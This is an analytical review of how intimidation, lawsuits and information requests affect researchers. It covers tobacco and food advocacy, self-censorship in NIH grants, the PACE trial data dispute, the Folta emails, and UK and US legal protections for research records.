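*Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 64 journal articles, news reports and other sources published between 2000 and 2021. Forty covered tobacco, 25 covered food and soft drinks, and six covered alcohol. Half described public attacks on someone's reputation, 14 described legal threats or lawsuits, and eight described information requests.

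Many of these sources agree that answering requests, complaints and lawsuits took resources away from research and campaigning, but they give few figures. One advocacy group spent $20,000 of its own money. More than a third of the sources do not discuss the effects of intimidation. The effects of lawsuits are better documented. American tobacco companies claimed that anti-smoking advertisements broke a legal settlement, and the campaigners spent years defending themselves before they won.

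Information requests take time to answer, and the material they produce can also be used to attack the people they target. In New Zealand, a consultant paid by several industries used requests to gather material on people who wanted tighter rules on tobacco, alcohol and infant formula. The material then appeared in defamatory blog posts. Some of the targets sued, and the consultant admitted in court that the attacks were untrue and that industry had paid for them.

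Very large requests seem to be rare. Lucibella notes that Halpern's report covered only about a dozen researchers over twenty years, though it was not a full count.

### Kempner's study of challenged grants

The most detailed evidence on how researchers change their topics and wording concerns sex research. This field does not strictly deal with a regulated risk, but the pressure came from Congress. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists whose NIH grants had come under political attack.

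In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. At a hearing in October, Republicans asked the head of NIH to justify those five grants and five others. The next day a committee staffer sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. Most of the grants concerned sexual behaviour, drug use or other HIV risks. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore the list, but NIH reviewed every grant. It found them all scientifically sound, and nobody lost any funding.

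The ten challenged grants and the list together involved 162 scientists. Kempner interviewed 30 of them between October 2005 and June 2006, including eight of the ten whose grants members of Congress had singled out. She drew the others at random from groups based on seniority and type of employer. She used the interviews to write a 12-minute online survey, which she sent to all 162 scientists. Eighty-two (51 per cent) answered.

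| What the scientists reported | Share of the 82 who answered | Minimum share of all 162 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from grant titles and summaries | 51% | 26% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% | 4% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% | 9% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) | 2% |

The last column shows the results if none of the 80 scientists who didn't answer changed anything. Even then, about a quarter of the whole group would have cut words from their applications.

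The words researchers cut included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most assumed the coalition had compiled its list by searching NIH's public database for keywords, so cutting the keywords was a sensible precaution. NIH staff often recommended it.

A smaller group changed the research itself. One team had already received reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men, but put off revising it. Others avoided studying abortion, emergency contraception or adolescent sexual health. Kempner writes in her abstract that a quarter of the scientists eliminated entire topics, but her results support a smaller figure, because the quarter includes the 7 per cent who only reframed their studies.

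Of the four who made bigger changes, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

In the survey, 55 per cent of respondents agreed that NIH was "less likely to fund research about sexual behaviors because of the current political environment", but only 34 per cent thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to many scientists expecting to keep their funding by censoring themselves.

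The attack also made some scientists more determined. Ten per cent felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a badge of honour and said it made them more committed to finishing and publicising their research. But they also censored themselves, so a scientist who speaks defiantly in public may still write cautious grant applications.

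Kempner acknowledges that her study cannot prove the controversy caused these changes. The scientists were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. One interview prompt was also leading, since it asked whether the controversy had put them off sex-related research. But the most frightened scientists may not have taken part. Three people refused because they feared their answers would be subpoenaed.

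### The flagged words of 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration began screening federal grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used this screening to measure self-censorship without relying on researchers' memories. They collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually publish such papers before peer review, so changes show up quickly. They compared papers from American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those from universities that depend on it less.

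After the screening began, the share of papers whose abstracts used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. This is a substantial drop, since only about 11 per cent of all the papers used flagged words this way. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, which suggests that some economists changed their topics as well as their wording. The drop also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so the loss of grants is unlikely to be the main explanation.

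The result is uncertain because the main estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a simpler before-and-after comparison meets it. When the team tracked individual economists and compared them by how much their university depended on federal money, the effect was half as large and could have been due to chance.

NIH went further and had the wording of existing grants changed. In March 2025 it told staff to have "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from grants that did not support such activities. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) found 5,461 continuing grants whose 2024 summaries contained a flagged word. A year later, 40 per cent of those summaries contained none. In the previous year, fewer than one in a thousand had lost all their flagged words.

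NIH uses software to read these summaries and calculate how much it spends on each subject. Almost every project in its minority health category stayed there if its summary had not changed, but only 16 per cent did if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although the projects kept their funding. The reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a group, and judged that 49 now described their aims differently. This does not show that the scientists changed their research. Similarly, in 2008 Kempner could not search the database to find out whether funding for sex research had fallen, because scientists had removed the keywords. In both cases, scrutiny of grants made it harder for the public to see what research it was funding.

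### Withdrawal from public debate

Danish researchers reported that colleagues had stopped defending their work in public during the campaign in parliament, and there are similar reports from Sweden. Mendy and Karlsson (2025), in *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, approached more than 50 climate researchers, starting with the holders of the largest grants. They interviewed 30 between October 2023 and January 2024 about their experiences of climate denial and how they handled it. Twenty-one had faced a hostile encounter or seen a close colleague face one. Critics usually attacked the researcher personally and seldom addressed the content of the research.

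Several of the Swedish researchers turned down television invitations because they expected abusive emails afterwards. Public bodies in Sweden have a duty to answer emails, which adds to the burden. One interviewee suggested answering only the emails that contained a question.

A Finnish survey shows how hard it is to interpret answers to a general question about pressure. In 2024 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that forestry companies, lobbyists and policymakers were trying to silence researchers. Lauri, Mauranen and colleagues then surveyed all the staff of their institute at the University of Helsinki for *Exploring Experiences of Silencing and Exterior Pressure among Climate and Atmospheric Scientists* (2026). Fifty-five people answered, about 20 per cent of the staff, and 13 said they had personally experienced silencing or pressure. Most of it came from within academia, and only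 a few reports concerned companies, public administration or social media. Some of the 13 censored themselves or gave in, and others talked to the people putting pressure on them.

The survey described in johansen.se's *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation* also found that the culprits often worked at the scientist's own institution. Half of the intimidated climate scientists thought the aim was to discourage particular research and public comment on it. But researchers in the humanities and social sciences faced similar levels of online abuse, so abuse alone does not show that someone is trying to protect a product from regulation.

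Recruitment also affects the results of such studies. For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 university communicators in nine countries and excluded volunteers who had no experience of hostility. This was reasonable for a study of how people cope, but the interviews can't show how common hostility is. A broader survey of 206 university communicators in late 2022 gives a better idea. Eleven per cent had very often seen attacks on the credibility of their university or its members, and 5 per cent had very often encountered emotional or physical aggression.

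The Wildlife Society's *Has Trump admin affected ecological research and management* reports that 48 per cent of ecologists mentioned being silenced in their communications. They were describing the effects of recent federal actions, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the effect of information requests or legislators' questions.

### Health and careers

Evidence of harm to health comes mostly from researchers' own accounts of how they felt. In Kempner's survey, 54 per cent felt nervous, fearful or even "paranoid" about the political environment. After a foreign news outlet edited an interview misleadingly, one Swedish researcher received threats against children not yet born. Public health researchers in the review by Evans-Reeves and colleagues called the attacks on them "wearying" and "distressing". None of these studies compared researchers' health before and after the attacks.

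Serious harm to careers seems to be less common than self-censorship. Rohner and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 4 per cent of American academics said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research, talks or other publications. Only two of the 64 sources on tobacco, food and alcohol mentioned staff leaving their jobs. But people who leave a field rarely publish articles about it, and in separate interviews, people said intimidation had driven them out of tobacco control. Kempner's survey has a similar gap. It covered only scientists who had already won an NIH grant, so it could not measure how many students or junior researchers chose a safer subject.

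Published accounts may also make fighting back seem more common than it is, because researchers who fight back are more likely to tell their story. When one nutrition researcher learned that a soft drink company was monitoring her, she published the times and places of her talks.

### The effects of requests and inquiries

Few studies separate official procedures from abuse by the public. Besides Kempner's, the closest is *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, which looked at NIH's investigations of scientists with ties to China. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. An investigation that can stop a grant will probably do more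 damage than a letter with questions. The wider tension between the two countries also discouraged joint projects.

The evidence on information requests is weaker. In *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) heard from 29 tobacco control researchers and advocates, who listed requests alongside death threats and media attacks. Global Witness, a campaign group, surveyed climate scientists mainly about online abuse. Its report, *Global hating how online abuse of climate scientists harms climate action*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, mentions information requests only as part of the history of harassment. Misinformation researchers faced records requests, death threats, the House inquiry and lawsuits, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*, so nobody can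 say how much of the damage to their field came from the requests alone.

In individual cases, requests have taken up researchers' time, led to legal bills and sometimes made a researcher withdraw. Monica Sanders, for example, left the National Academies' climate panel because she feared such requests. Many others may avoid certain topics for the same reason, but no study seems to have compared researchers who received requests with similar researchers who did not. Such a study would be possible because many public bodies log the requests they receive.

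### Delays to regulation

The tobacco and food industries often failed to stop new rules but delayed them. Evans-Reeves and colleagues found significant delays to tobacco laws in the United States, Nepal and India, and to food rules in the Philippines. The companies were usually also lobbying politicians or suing governments, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from pressure on researchers. In Argentina, a province recommended against ratifying the international tobacco control treaty after campaigners were threatened in newspaper articles. The industry had also opposed the treaty in other ways, and it is unclear what part the threats played.

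Pressure can also weaken the proposals that reach a government. After complaints and legal threats, some American tobacco control groups shifted their work from smoke-free laws to helping individual smokers quit, which threatened the industry less.

In several countries, campaigners who corrected false claims, exposed the companies or went to court later saw the rules they wanted pass. That does not prove that fighting back works, since people may be more willing to fight where they already have a good chance of winning. The sources also mostly cover proposed rules, so they may miss cases where pressure stopped a study that would have revealed a hazard and no rule was ever proposed.

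## How can harassment be told from legitimate scrutiny?

A hostile request can still lead to information the public ought to have. In the PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and in a dispute over genetically modified crops, researchers or their supporters described the requests as harassment. The documents then revealed information that patients and consumers had good reason to want. A useful test for harassment has to give a sensible answer in both cases.

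### The PACE trial

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME, is a disabling illness of unknown cause. The PACE trial compared treatments for it in 641 British patients and cost about £5 million, much of it public money. One group had only specialist medical care. The others had that care plus cognitive behavioural therapy, gradually increasing ("graded") exercise, or "pacing", which means staying within the limits of the illness. In 2011 the researchers reported in *The Lancet* that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise improved fatigue and physical function. Two years later they reported that 22 per cent of patients in each of these two groups had recovered.

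Many patients objected that the researchers had loosened their definition of recovery since publishing the trial plan. The plan required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the new definition required only 60. Patients could join the trial with a score of up to 65, so someone could get worse and still meet this part of the definition.

Queen Mary University of London, the main sponsor, logged 37 information requests about the trial from February 2011, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2016). The university supplied information for 13 and refused 16. It said that Peter White, one of the trial's leaders, had to deal with most of the requests himself and felt harassed. It also had evidence of a campaign, as a moderator of a patients' forum had called information requests "our best weapon" and asked for more of them.

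The First-tier Tribunal (2013), which hears appeals about information requests, let the university withhold the minutes of the trial's committees. The judges added that the university could have refused the request as vexatious, although it had not relied on that ground. They thought people who made such requests were too often "playing the man and not the ball". *Academic Freedom and FOI* (2013), a post about the ruling on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, notes that these remarks did not bear directly on the case.

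In March 2016 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) let a university refuse a patient's request for 32 numbers. The patient, who had taught mathematics, wanted the averages and standard deviations behind a published graph that was too small to read accurately. He had never sent the university an information request before, and it admitted that producing the numbers might not be difficult. But he had made videos criticising the trial, and the ICO decided that he belonged to the campaign against it. The ICO also allowed the refusal partly because an answer on a public website would probably lead to more requests.

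Another patient, Alem Matthees, had asked in March 2014 for anonymised data on individual patients to calculate the results as the original plan required. The university argued that somebody might identify the patients, and that they had not agreed to publication. It also cited an earlier release of about 600 pages, after which two participants had withdrawn their consent and the trial had lost four months, as Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016) recounts. The ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015) nevertheless rejected all four exemptions the university had claimed.

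The tribunal dismissed the university's appeal in August 2016 by two to one. The majority thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could identify a patient from the data. Riley (2016), in *'We wanted good science'*, an article for a patients' charity, quotes the judges' finding that one of the university's expert witnesses had "exaggerated his evidence". According to an extract from the judgment that a reader posted on Retraction Watch, Trudie Chalder, one of the trial's leaders, accepted that people had said unpleasant things about the researchers but had not threatened them. The 2013 tribunal had written of threats driving researchers out of the field.

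The university released the data on the last day it could have appealed, according to *QMUL releases the PACE data* (2016) by MEAction, a patients' network. MEAction put the university's legal costs at more than £200,000, a figure Applied Clinical Trials repeated. Matthees, the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire and two colleagues then applied the original definition of recovery to the data.

| Treatment | Recovered, as published in 2013 | Recovered, by the original definition |
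|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 22% | 7% |
| Graded exercise | 22% | 4% |
| Pacing | 8% | 2% |
| Specialist medical care alone | 7% | 3% |

The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The trial's researchers replied that doctors have no agreed definition of recovery, and that the researchers had changed theirs before analysing the recovery data. They preferred the new definition because it gave results closer to those of earlier studies and to their own clinical experience. That is a weak reason to depart from a published plan, since a trial is supposed to test such expectations. The timing of the change also mattered, but the university refused to answer a request about it. The ICO accepted in March 2015 that this request was vexatious, according to *Queen Mary University of London (Education (University))*.

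The treatments may still have helped some patients. In September 2016 the researchers published their own analysis of improvement, a lower bar than recovery, using the original plan. About 20 per cent of patients improved with either therapy, compared with 10 per cent of those who had medical care alone. The 2011 paper had reported about 60 and 45 per cent. The patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, so some of the remaining difference may reflect what they expected.

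In October 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, stopped recommending graded exercise programmes for the illness. It kept cognitive behavioural therapy only to help people live with their symptoms, not as a cure. The institute had reviewed many other trials and patients' own accounts, so the release of the PACE data was at most one cause of the change. Some of the trial's researchers still dispute the guideline.

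Later decisions about the trial were mixed. In *Queen Mary University of London* (2018), decided in February, the ICO let the university withhold people's names and a patient organisation's contributions from the committee minutes, but rejected its main argument for withholding the rest. The next month the ICO ordered the university to release statements about conflicts of interest. In November it found another request about the trial vexatious, and the tribunal agreed. The campaign therefore burdened White, but it also led to an important correction.

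### US Right to Know and Kevin Folta

US Right to Know campaigns for labels on genetically modified food and got much of its early money from the Organic Consumers Association, which opposes such food. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Columbia Journalism Review* (2015), in early 2015 the group asked at least four American universities for 14 researchers' correspondence since 2012 with Monsanto, other companies and a public relations firm. Its director, Gary Ruskin, wanted to know how academics had been "appropriated into the PR machine for the chemical-agro industry". The Columbia Journalism Review, which quoted him, commented that ideologically driven requests are often meant to disrupt research.

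One of the 14 was Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida who gave talks defending genetically modified crops. He had said publicly that he had no financial ties to Monsanto. The emails showed that in 2014 the company gave $25,000 for his programme to teach scientists and farmers how to talk about biotechnology. Folta had promised a Monsanto executive "a solid return on the investment". A public relations firm had also drafted answers for him to post on an industry website, and he had used some of them almost word for word.

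*The New York Times* ran the story on its front page in September 2015. Physics Today's *Public access to scientists' email increasingly politicized* (2015) contrasts it with Halpern's report, because in this case the requesters were pursuing researchers whose work helped private interests. The *Times* also reported that organic food companies had funded Charles Benbrook, an academic critic of genetically modified crops.

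Folta replied that the money went to the university and paid for travel and workshops, not for his research or salary. He said nobody had told him what to think and that his statements about the crops were accurate. He later said that using the firm's text was a mistake. The university found no wrongdoing, but it gave the money to a campus food pantry after Folta received threats.

The emails did not show that Monsanto had influenced Folta's research, but people at his talks would have wanted to know that the company helped pay for the talks. The request was also narrower than some critics implied, because it concerned letters to companies and their publicists, not all of a scientist's email. The request did put pressure on Folta, and US Right to Know's own funders had an interest in the result.

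### Three ways to tell them apart

The British rules on vexatious requests come from a dispute about a footbridge. Alan Dransfield had asked Devon County Council for documents about its protection against lightning. The request was simple, but it followed years of letters and other requests to the council. In January 2013 the Upper Tribunal held that the council could take this history into account and refuse. It named four things to consider:

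- the burden on the authority and its staff
- the requester's motive
- the value or serious purpose of the request
- any harassment of staff or distress to them.

The Upper Tribunal did not score its four considerations or require them all to support the same conclusion. According to the ICO's 2016 decision, an authority should ask whether a request is likely to cause a "disproportionate or unjustified" amount of disruption, irritation or distress. A request that takes a lot of work may therefore deserve an answer if the information is important, and an authority may be justified in refusing a small request that is part of a long campaign.

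The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop focused more on behaviour. In *Nature* in January 2016, they listed ten areas where "red flags" may appear about a researcher or a critic, including expertise, disciplinary boundaries and communication. One red flag about a researcher was promoting work that had not been peer reviewed. They also advised scientists to ignore critics who are abusive or illogical, or who repeat points that others have already rebutted. MetaFilter's *Research integrity* (2016) reproduces the passage containing this advice.

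Lewandowsky and Bishop both support sharing data, as Lewandowsky points out in *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, published on Shaping Tomorrow's World. After publishing research on conspiracy theories among people who reject climate science, he himself received several information requests, which he estimated took staff more than 100 hours. He and Bishop meant the list to help universities decide how to respond to critics, and it has no legal force.

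Halpern's *Freedom to Bully* has no formal test, but its examples suggest one based on the documents requested. Under this test, the public should be able to find out who funds academics and whether the funders influence their work, how a university spends its money, and how officials make decisions. Researchers should be able to keep their drafts, notes, peer reviews and frank discussions with colleagues private. Halpern also wants researchers to publish their data and methods without waiting for a request.

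Halpern applies this standard to people with different politics. Students at the University of Kansas requested an economics lecturer's emails about his relationship with the billionaire Koch brothers, and the lecturer sued to stop the release. The American Association of University Professors usually criticises broad requests for academics' emails, but its Kansas branch defended this one and the association helped raise the money for it. Halpern agrees that the public should be able to learn about such relationships. By the same reasoning, Folta's emails with Monsanto about its $25,000 should be open, but his comments on a colleague's draft should not.

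### The fear of hiding misconduct

Journalists worry that universities would use any of these tests to keep embarrassing documents secret. In August 2015 Paul Thacker and Charles Seife criticised Halpern's report on a blog run by the publisher PLOS. Thacker had earlier investigated drug companies' payments to academics for the Senate Finance Committee. PLOS removed the post after complaints. In a reply that Genetic Literacy Project (2015) reposted, the Union of Concerned Scientists summed up Thacker and Seife's view as a belief that harassment is worth tolerating for the sake of transparency.

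In a dispute over Michael Mann's emails, 17 media organisations and a press freedom group accepted that scientists need some privacy. But they warned the court that a broad exemption from disclosure could conceal how a university spends its money, and even crimes. Their concern has some basis. Pennsylvania's open records law largely exempts Pennsylvania State University, which made it harder for reporters to find out what officials had known about child sexual abuse by a football coach.

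The Union replied that transparency laws serve everyone and that lawmakers can distinguish their legitimate use from harassment. Halpern himself criticises the Pennsylvania exemption as too broad, because he wants to protect certain documents rather than whole institutions.

This answers the objection well when the suspicion concerns money. It works less well for scientific misconduct, because the evidence may be in the correspondence Halpern wants to protect. Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit, for example, used private correspondence to ask a colleague to delete emails. A list of grants would have disclosed Monsanto's money, but not that a public relations firm had drafted Folta's answers. A rule that protects correspondence therefore needs an exception when someone can give a specific reason to suspect misconduct. Disliking the result should not be enough, or a company could use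 the exception to get any scientist's emails.

### The difficulty of judging motive

The former mathematics teacher, for example, had mixed motives. The ICO accepted that he genuinely wanted to analyse the PACE data, but also found that he was part of a campaign to discredit the trial. Both could be true, since anyone who thinks a study is wrong will hope that the data discredit it.

Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016) also questioned the basis of Lewandowsky and Bishop's list in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*. In a letter to *Nature*, *Transparency much more complex*, they wrote that the list relied on accounts from a narrow range of experts invited to a Royal Society meeting, which Pearce had attended. They also thought it reduced complicated matters to simple opposites. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2016) was harsher, and accused Lewandowsky and Bishop's article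 of breaking the norms of science.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought most of the list reasonable, but in *Will transparency damage science* (2016) he objected to treating the promotion of work that has not been peer reviewed as a warning sign. He cares more about whether researchers publish the details of what they did, so that anyone can check the work.

Lewandowsky and Bishop had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that no single sign is conclusive and that one should look for "a preponderance of troubling signs". This test protects a critic whose only fault is rudeness, but it does not protect a critic who is right but also rude, persistent and unqualified. Several of the PACE campaigners would have done badly on tone or formal expertise. Matthees was a patient, and he helped write a reanalysis that passed peer review.

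The Court of Appeal gave a better answer in Dransfield's case in 2015. Lady Justice Arden wrote that a vengeful motive can be evidence that a request is vexatious, but not if the request is for important information that ought to be public. On that view, motive matters mainly when the value of the information is doubtful. ICO guidance also requires an authority to have evidence that requests are connected before it treats them as a campaign.

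The decision on the 32 numbers came a year after Arden's judgment, but the ICO gave much more weight to the campaign than to the value of the numbers. It reasoned that the campaign reduced the value of the request. That seems wrong, because the numbers would have been just as useful to a doctor reading the paper, no matter who had asked for them.

### Three invented requests

Suppose a scientist at a British university has linked a food colouring to hyperactivity in children at 40 schools. The government is considering a ban. Three kinds of request arrive.

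A man who has mocked the study online asks for the data behind its main table. The file contains no names, ages or schools, and checking it would take two hours. Separately, a law firm that won't name its client politely asks for all the scientist's emails over five years. She has about 30,000, and reading them at a minute each would take 500 hours. She has also had a grant from a company that sells natural colourings. Forty people copy a template from a campaign website, and each asks for the results from a different school. The university has never published these results, and each answer would take an hour.

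| Request | The Dransfield considerations | Lewandowsky and Bishop's warning signs | Halpern's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind a published table | Answer, unless the university treats it as part of a campaign | Signs against the requester, but both authors favour sharing data | Release |
| Five years of email | Probably refuse unless the firm narrows it | Little in the polite letter itself to raise concern | Release emails about the grant; protect drafts and discussions with colleagues |
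| Forty linked requests | Uncertain: 40 hours and a clear campaign, but useful data | Repetition suggests harassment | Release the data |

The request for the table is the easiest to judge. The data would let others check a result that may lead to a ban, and providing it would take little work. The requester's mockery should not matter. But the PACE decision shows that a university could use the Dransfield considerations to refuse even this request if it had received enough others like it. Halpern's criteria protect the requester better because they depend on what he asked for.

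A test based on behaviour is least helpful for the emails, because a large company can pay a lawyer to write a courteous letter, while a frightened parent may write an angry one. The 500 hours of reading do not count towards the cost limit, but they do count as a burden under *Dransfield*. The university could therefore explain this burden and invite the firm to ask only for emails with the colouring company. This narrower request would resemble US Right to Know's and would show whether the company had tried to influence the study. The firm might have a good reason to want the other emails, such as a suspicion that the scientist had invented some results, but it should then say what it suspects.

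The tests give the most conflicting results for the forty linked requests. Together the requests would exceed the 18-hour cost limit, so the university could probably refuse them all without addressing motive. They are also obviously part of a campaign. But the results might show that the effect came from only two or three schools, which both parents and the company would want to know. The university could publish all the results in one table, which might take five hours instead of forty. If some classes were so small that parents could recognise a child, it could combine those schools, or give independent analysts confidential access, as in the reanalysis of the Six Cities study.

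The template, the company's stake and the forty letters might together amount to organised pressure on the scientist. That would be a good reason for the university to take over the work of responding, but not to keep the results secret.

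## Which legal protections exist, and how well do they hold?

Few laws protect researchers as such. Most of the laws that help them protect one kind of document, such as an unfinished study or a patient's record, and only against one or two kinds of demand. A company that fails with a subpoena can therefore try a records request, as R.J. Reynolds did in Georgia. The protections also differ from place to place. Courts in Virginia and Arizona reached opposite results after the same group asked two public universities for climate scientists' emails.

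### Unfinished research in the United Kingdom

A British university can refuse an information request because it would cost too much to answer, because it is vexatious, or because of what the documents contain. Until October 2014, the main protection for an unfinished study was section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that somebody already intends to publish. Queen Mary University of London used it to withhold figures on patients in the PACE trial whose condition had got worse. In May 2013 a tribunal upheld the refusal because the university planned to publish the figures in a journal and needed time for peer review. Section 22 does not cover material that nobody intends to publish, such as results the researchers have discarded.

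Parliament then added section 22A, which is broader. Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a public authority can now withhold any information from a research programme if three conditions hold:

- the programme is continuing
- somebody intends to publish a report of it
- early release would harm the programme, a person taking part in it or the authority itself, or would be likely to.

The report need not include the requested information. The ICO's *Information intended for future publication and research information (sections 22 and 22A)* (2024) explains that "likely" can mean less than an even chance, provided the risk is significant. The authority must also weigh the public interest, and the ICO thinks it is generally in the public interest to let researchers finish before outsiders examine their work.

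The exemption can still apply after a report has been published. In October 2023 Peter Stead asked the University of York for the materials behind *Safe to Speak Up?*, a published report on sexual harassment in film and television. Only one of the 18 interviewees was a man, and Stead suspected the sample was biased. He did not ask for the interviews or anything that would identify the interviewees. The university held funding proposals, ethics forms, drafts and data analysis, and refused to release any of it because the researcher planned further publications. The ICO upheld the refusal in March 2024.

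Stead appealed, arguing that nobody had explained what harm the release would do. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument in *Peter Stead v The Information Commissioner* (2024). The judges accepted that competitors might copy the researcher's ideas, even though this risk was "non-specific and theoretical". They also found no evidence that the university, which did not take part in the appeal, could separate the material behind the published report from the rest. Stead later failed to get permission to appeal further, according to the ICO's *University of York* (2024).

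Section 22A is therefore a strong protection, perhaps too strong. Researchers may publish their most important finding early in a programme that continues for years, and a government may act on the finding in the meantime. The public interest test should prevent the worst delays. In Stead's case the tribunal gave particular weight to the programme being due to end about a year after his request, so a university whose programme had no end date would have a weaker case. In another dispute between Stead and York, the First-tier Tribunal held in *Peter Stead v The Information Commissioner* (2025) that the university had been wrong to treat a request as vexatious.

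The section 22A exemption can also cover a researcher's dealings with industry. In June 2024 the ICO let Queen Mary withhold a professor's emails with Polaris, a pharmaceutical company, but criticised the university for not confirming in time whether it held them. There may have been good scientific reasons to keep these emails private. But the public learned of Monsanto's help for Kevin Folta from emails with the company, and a university could use the exemption to delay a similar discovery.

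The exemption no longer applies once the programme has ended and all its planned reports have been published. It never applies to environmental information, so many climate and pesticide researchers have to rely on an exception in the environmental regulations for unfinished documents and incomplete data.

### Personal, confidential and commercial information

Other exemptions protect the people and companies involved in a study, whether or not the research is finished. Section 40 covers personal data, section 41 covers information supplied in confidence, and section 43 covers commercial interests. Queen Mary relied on all three, as well as section 22A, when it refused to give Alem Matthees the PACE trial data.

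Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*, a law firm's summary of the 2016 ruling, explains why each argument failed. Section 22A did not apply because Matthees had made his request before it took effect. Most of the dispute was about personal data. The tribunal asked whether a "motivated intruder" could identify a patient from the anonymous scores. Such a person is competent and determined, but has no specialist knowledge and does not break the law to get information. The university's expert suggested that activists could combine the scores with health service records, but the tribunal found it implausible that a health service employee would break the law and professional rules to help them. The university had also shared anonymous data from the trial with other scientists already.

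The confidentiality argument failed for the same reason, since releasing data that identify nobody does not breach a patient's confidence. The university also claimed that release would damage its commercial interests by deterring future patients and funders, but it had too little evidence for this.

The ruling gives the public a fair way to check a trial without exposing the patients. It would give much less access to a study based on long interviews with a few people, because readers might recognise them from their stories. Universities can rely on section 36, which covers the frank exchange of views, to protect researchers' own discussions. Information Rights and Wrongs notes that this exemption let Queen Mary withhold the minutes of the trial's committees in 2013. None of these exemptions gives researchers a general right to keep their correspondence private.

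### Data held by American grantees

American researchers outside government have some protection because the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only "agency records". The U.S. Supreme Court settled how that limit applies to government-funded studies in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980).

The case concerned the University Group Diabetes Program, a group of private doctors and scientists who had used federal grants to compare diabetes treatments. They reported that certain drugs increased the risk of heart disease, and the government moved to restrict the drugs' labelling and use. Doctors who disputed the findings asked for the raw data. The government had the right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of them, but had never done so.

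The court held by seven votes to two that the data were not agency records. An agency must create or obtain a document before the public can request it. Rehnquist wrote for the majority that a federal grant does not turn a private organisation into an agency. Justice William Brennan dissented because he thought the public should be able to see data closely connected to an agency's work and important for understanding its decisions.

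Brennan's concern was reasonable, because the government was acting on a study that its critics could not check. Congress partly agreed in 1998 and passed the Shelby Amendment, which opened the data behind published findings that agencies use in regulation. But federal grant rules exclude drafts, plans for future research, peer reviews and messages between colleagues from the data that researchers must release. Researchers at private universities can therefore still withhold most of their correspondence from federal information requests, unless they have sent it to an agency. Government scientists have to rely on other exemptions, including one for internal deliberations. Since 2016, agencies have been able to use that exemption only if they can foresee that release would cause harm.

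*Forsham* does not protect researchers at public universities whose records come under state law. Some states protect research explicitly. Nebraska exempts unpublished academic and scientific work in progress, and Oklahoma lets a public body withhold information if its release could affect a study's conduct or outcome. In other states, researchers may have to wait for a court to decide what an old and vague exemption means.

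### The attorney general's demand for Michael Mann's records

Michael Mann worked at the University of Virginia from 1999 to 2005. In 2010 the state's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, sent the university two identical civil investigative demands for records connected with five of Mann's research grants. He relied on the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act and said he was investigating whether Mann had used false data to get public money.

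The university asked a court to set the demands aside, and in August 2010 the trial judge did so because Cuccinelli had not explained what Mann was supposed to have done wrong. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rector & Visitors of University of Virginia v. Cuccinelli*, the judge also held that Cuccinelli could not investigate four of the five grants because the federal government had paid for them. But the judge thought Cuccinelli could investigate the fifth, which the university had funded, and left him free to issue a better demand.

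Cuccinelli appealed, and in March 2012 the Supreme Court of Virginia ended the matter on a different ground. The Act let him send a demand to any "person", which it defined to include a corporation. The university was legally a public corporation, so the argument seemed simple. Millette (2012), in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia*, gave the majority's reasons for rejecting it:

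- Under a long-standing rule, a general law does not bind state agencies unless it names them or clearly must include them. Virginia's legislature had named public bodies in other laws when it wanted to cover them.
- The Act lets the state recover money from a "person" who has defrauded it. If the university counted as a person, it would be on both sides, as part of the state and as a possible defendant.
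- Some state agencies are corporations and others are not, and the legislature had no obvious reason to cover only the corporations.

One judge partly dissented. She agreed that these demands were defective but thought the university was subject to the Act, which would have let Cuccinelli issue new ones.

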